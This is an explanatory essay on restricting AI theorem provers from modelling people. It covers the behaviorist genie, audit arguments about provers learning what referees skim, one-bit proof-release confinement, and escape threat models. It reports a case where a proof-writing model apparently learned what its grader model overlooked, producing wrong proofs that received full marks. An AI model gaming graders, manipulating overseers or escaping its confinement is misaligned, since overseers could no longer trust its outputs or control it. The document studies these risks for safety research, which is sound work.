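Training a model on mathematics alone would show how much a model can learn about people from mathematical text. Some AI safety researchers are also interested in such systems because an AI that has learned little about people should be less able to deceive them, and it could still do a lot of useful mathematics.

### Keeping an AI ignorant of minds

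Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the "behaviorist genie". Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes it as an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user and whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still be extremely good at understanding materials and machines. But it would have trouble manipulating its programmers or improving itself, and it would not simulate anyone in enough detail that the simulation might suffer. The article presents the restriction as a way to make a safe AI easier to build, but one that would probably leave most other control problems unsolved.

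Arbital sketches two designs. In one, the AI detects when a question is turning into a question about minds and switches to the approved models. In the other, people build the AI from parts they understand and approve each new subject before the AI can model it. People would find it hard to keep up if the AI asked for a new subject every second.

The first design needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a person, even indirectly through something people have influenced, such as mathematical literature. A strict rule against such modelling would stop the AI from learning which theorems are in Mathlib, because people chose them.

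A system trained only on mathematics would be ignorant of people simply because it had never read about them. Nothing in its design would stop it from modelling them if it later came across the right data.

### Proofs that look right

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case against modelling people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. If the AI knows only about transit, inspectors' approval is decent evidence that its designs are good. But if it also knows what people approve of, the designs may look good because it has learned to please inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests and neglects the material.

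The same argument applies to proofs. Suppose a prover with no knowledge of referees writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are right. Referees accept 95% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. That is 95 right proofs and 45 wrong ones, so 68% of the accepted proofs are right. Now suppose a prover with the same mathematical ability has learned which parts of a proof referees skim, and gets half of its wrong proofs accepted. Referees then accept 95 right proofs and 450 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted proofs are right.

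In general, acceptance changes the odds that a proof is right as follows:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (a / b)

Referees accepted correct proofs at 19 times the rate of wrong ones, but the prover's knowledge of the referees reduced that ratio to 1.9. Training that rewards acceptance could have the same effect, even if the prover doesn't intend to deceive.

The history of the four colour theorem shows that mathematicians' first reactions to a proof can be a poor guide to its correctness. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof has held up, but it needed a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and many mathematicians disliked it. A system that learned only from readers'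 first reactions would learn to write proofs that convince readers, as Kempe's did, even when they contain errors.

A system can also learn to satisfy a grader without knowing much about people. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier system in which a language model wrote proofs of olympiad problems, a model acting as grader criticised them, and the writer revised them. On 28 of 30 problems, the grader gave the final solution full marks five times, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues suspect that the repeated feedback taught the writer what the grader would overlook.

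Their own system makes the audit more independent by giving doubtful steps from a proof to fresh copies of the model, which try to prove both each step and its negation without access to the original argument. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a similar bias arises without human models. Developers who keep rejecting and fixing systems with visible flaws will tend to end up with one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure towards hidden flaws weaker than it would be for a system that models its auditors directly. Dang and colleagues' example suggests that it can still be strong when the feedback is frequent and detailed.

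Human and automatic judges also miss different things. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), automatic judges gave credit to "solutions" that only restated the problem and added an error message, while human judges scored them all zero. People have relied on style as a clue. Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians used to be recognizable by their bad writing, and that AI "has broken that signal".

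### How far machine checking solves the problem

*Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little computation. If a proof checker accepted one wrong proof in a million, it would almost certainly reject all 900 wrong proofs in the earlier example. Information about what referees skim would give the prover no advantage.

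People still have to decide whether the formal theorem matches what they meant. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions for accepting Alpöge's proof: the formal statement had to be correct, the code had to compile, it had to prove that exact statement, and the proof had to be valid. Programs could test the last three, but experts in Lean and number theory had to vet the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared. This suited an audit, because the prover had no influence over the statement.

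An AI that writes its own statements removes this protection. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and Lean can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. A reader who expects ordinary subtraction could easily misunderstand a longer theorem that relies on this convention. The course notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* make the general point that "provable is not faithful". *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that a person check the question and leave the answer to the verifier.

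Checkers can also contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in newly found bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded with more independent checkers and with checkers that are formally proved correct. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being explicitly asked.

The audit of the Riemann proof also used AI. Sutherland (2026) says in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. This overlap matters little, because separate programs did the checking, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.

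Machine checking therefore answers most of the audit argument when people have chosen and understood the statement being proved. It doesn't help with a transit system, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of a good one.

### Manipulation and bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about what an AI might do outside its assigned task. A good psychological model of its overseers would help the AI predict their mistakes, hide its activities or manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore regard a system that models people accurately as close in design to one that manipulates them.

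Kumar and Garrabrant's argument from bugs concerns programmers who intend to build an AI for a limited task but accidentally build one that pursues some objective without limit. In that case, the two would prefer an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, because an AI whose objective encodes human preferences will work towards what people least want if a programmer gets a sign wrong. A puzzle-solving AI could still do great harm by taking resources for its work, so the argument applies mainly to the worst outcomes.

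### What an absorbed taste adds

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. In mathematics, for example, frequent questions about decimal digits suggest a community that counts in tens, and the shortness of Mathlib's entries suggests readers who can't keep much in mind at once. Still, a model can learn to predict short statements without inferring that readers exist.

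If a model's outputs merely resemble what mathematicians chose to write, its mathematical taste adds very little risk. For example, preferring theorems that draw on several areas would not help it deceive anyone.

The ability to predict mathematicians' judgments is more of a concern. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a system that accurately predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. A model that predicts which theorems mathematicians will admire is a narrow version of such a system. It could propose conjectures that appeal to a funding committee but lead nowhere, and the committee's approval would become weaker evidence of their value. A proof checker would not detect the problem, since the conjectures could be well formed and even true.

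Manipulation becomes a serious concern if the model represents mathematicians as agents with beliefs, aims and weaknesses. It could then work out which claim a particular reader would accept without checking. But a model's good mathematical taste is poor evidence that it has this ability, as the success of Gangloff's weighted sum shows.

### Clues about the outside world

In an online exchange about an AI that only writes proofs, one side argued that pure mathematics gives too few clues about the physical world for the AI to threaten it. On this view, the AI would not need to know that the world existed. Developers could train it without human data, or include programming in its training if they first removed variable names and other revealing details.

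Critics answered that people can't reliably secure computers against other people, let alone against a superhuman program. An AI might not need to know anything personal about its developers to escape its software environment. The developers would also want to understand its proofs, which takes far richer communication than a yes or no. One defender accepted that such an AI might not do anything world-changing, and claimed only that a somewhat superhuman proof assistant would be safer than an equally capable general AI.

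An AI trained only on pure mathematics would plausibly get few clues about the physical world, but how few depends on what "pure mathematics" includes. An AI trained from the axioms of arithmetic would see no physics, while one trained on research papers would read about equations for heat, waves and fluids, often in three dimensions. The second AI would have a good idea of what kind of world to expect, even though it would not know that the equations describe a real one.

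Yudkowsky doubts that leaving out data about people would be enough to stop a system from modelling them. He expects the ability to prove very deep theorems to overlap with general problem-solving ability, much as training a system to drive red cars would also make it able to drive blue ones. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for making tools and dealing with one another. He allows that a shallower system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining many memorised patterns with a deep search. AlphaGeometry and MINIMO, which were trained without human text, showed no sign of knowing about people, but both were far too limited to test his claim.

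### Ignorance or oversight

Garrabrant has since changed his main reason for wanting to avoid human models, and now emphasises how hard it is to look inside an AI and tell legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Any sign that an AI is thinking about people is a warning if it is supposed to think only about physics, but is much harder to interpret if the AI has to think about its overseers to do its job.

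Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed this with Garrabrant and put more trust in oversight. People can give an AI feedback on its results alone or also on how it reached them. The two agreed that feedback on its reasoning teaches the AI a lot about people. Without such feedback, though, the AI might reason in ways that nobody understands. Shah thought that an AI confined to science and mathematics would be less risky if it was only somewhat smarter than people, and much more frightening if its intelligence had no limit. An AI with unlimited intelligence might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control them, and it could learn quickly.

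Mathematics partly avoids this dilemma because Lean can check every step of a written proof without the AI learning anything about a human reviewer. But the written proof may not show how the AI found the proof or why it chose to work on that theorem. Checking either would still require people, or tools for inspecting the model.

Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought the approach likely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted more research into the approach because its risks differ from those of AI that models people, and he was not satisfied with the other options. Shah preferred to put the effort into oversight, which he considered far more likely to work.

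### The cost in performance

Shah's main objection is that a useful AI needs a lot of information about what people want. He measures this information in bits, each of which halves the number of possible behaviours or goals. An AI with enough bits to behave as people want will understand people well, and one without enough will be less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise the similar difficulty that people often leave important things out when they specify a task. An unnamed commenter on the Arbital article doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety.

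This objection is weaker for theorem-proving than for most work, because a formal statement specifies the task completely. Even so, the leading results of 2026 came from general models. In August, Anthropic described an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis that Claude made while trying to prove the hypothesis. Claude also offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A system with no knowledge of people could hardly have made that useful recommendation.

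Developers have invested much less in mathematics-only systems, so comparing them with general systems is not a fair test of what they could do. A shortage of training data used to be an obvious obstacle, but AI-written proofs are reducing it. At ten tokens per line, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would be 170 million tokens, about three times the Mathlib data used to train one earlier prover. But Claude learned from the web, so a system trained on its proofs may pick up habits that Claude learned from people.

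### Removing names and comments

Developers could delete authors' names, acknowledgements, comments and informal explanations from the training data, and replace descriptive theorem names with codes. This would remove explicit opinions and much of what models use to identify individuals.

Stripping names and comments from a formal library would not remove taste. Most of the measurements that Gangloff used to predict mathematicians' choices need neither. The stripped library would still contain the theorems people chose to include and the definitions they built for later use, and a model trained on it could learn these choices without learning who made them.

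How much usefulness a system would lose depends on its job. A prover that receives a formal statement might lose little, although informal explanations may help models learn. A research assistant would lose much more, because it could not discuss a theorem by name, explain why a proof works or tell a newcomer which results to read first.

### Training from axioms

Starting from axioms also removes the human library. People would still choose the axioms and the reward, and they would probably keep the versions whose output they liked. Picking the best of 64 versions conveys at most six bits about the developers' preferences (2⁶ = 64), so a hundred such rounds would convey at most 600 bits. That is tiny compared with a library, but all of it concerns what the developers approve of.

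The drawback is that nothing in the AI's training steers it toward what interests mathematicians, as MINIMO's padded conjectures showed. A stronger system might find theorems that people would value, but somebody would have to pick them out, as with the billions of theorems that TongGeometry produced. The AI might also invent useful definitions with no human equivalent, and people would then have to translate its work before they could judge it.

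### Releasing only checked proofs

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a much stricter arrangement, in which a person supplies a formal statement and the AI writes a proof. A checker reads the proof, reports in a single bit whether it is correct, and then discards the proof. The same arrangement works for any problem where a program can quickly check a proposed solution.

This restricts what the AI can tell people but not what it knows, so it could have read the whole web and have an excellent model of its users. If the checker and the statement are sound, a "yes" is reliable whatever the AI's aims are, but a "no" could mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it chose to withhold one. Four thousand questions would release at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, although the choice of which theorems to prove could still influence what people do next.

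Under the one-bit rule, mathematicians would lose the explanation. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation five days after its release. Under the rule, mathematicians would not even have the 17 million lines to extract one from. A looser rule that released checked proofs would let them study the argument but would also give the AI far more room to communicate.

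The AI could not suggest questions either. A sceptic in a published dialogue about this kind of system says that most work in his field, the theory of safe AI, consists of thinking up theorems. He estimates that a perfect prover would have advanced the field by perhaps a week or a month. Letting the AI propose theorems would make it much more useful, but would also give it a way to steer research. To propose them well, it would need some sense of what people care about.

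People could choose the problems themselves. Choosing one from a known list of 4,000 gives the AI at most 12 bits of information about their preferences. Alternatively, they could use two separate systems, an adviser with human taste to suggest problems and a prover that returns only checked proofs. People would choose among the suggestions and check the formal statements. Only the adviser would need information about why people care about a problem, and it could still recommend attractive problems that lead to no further results.
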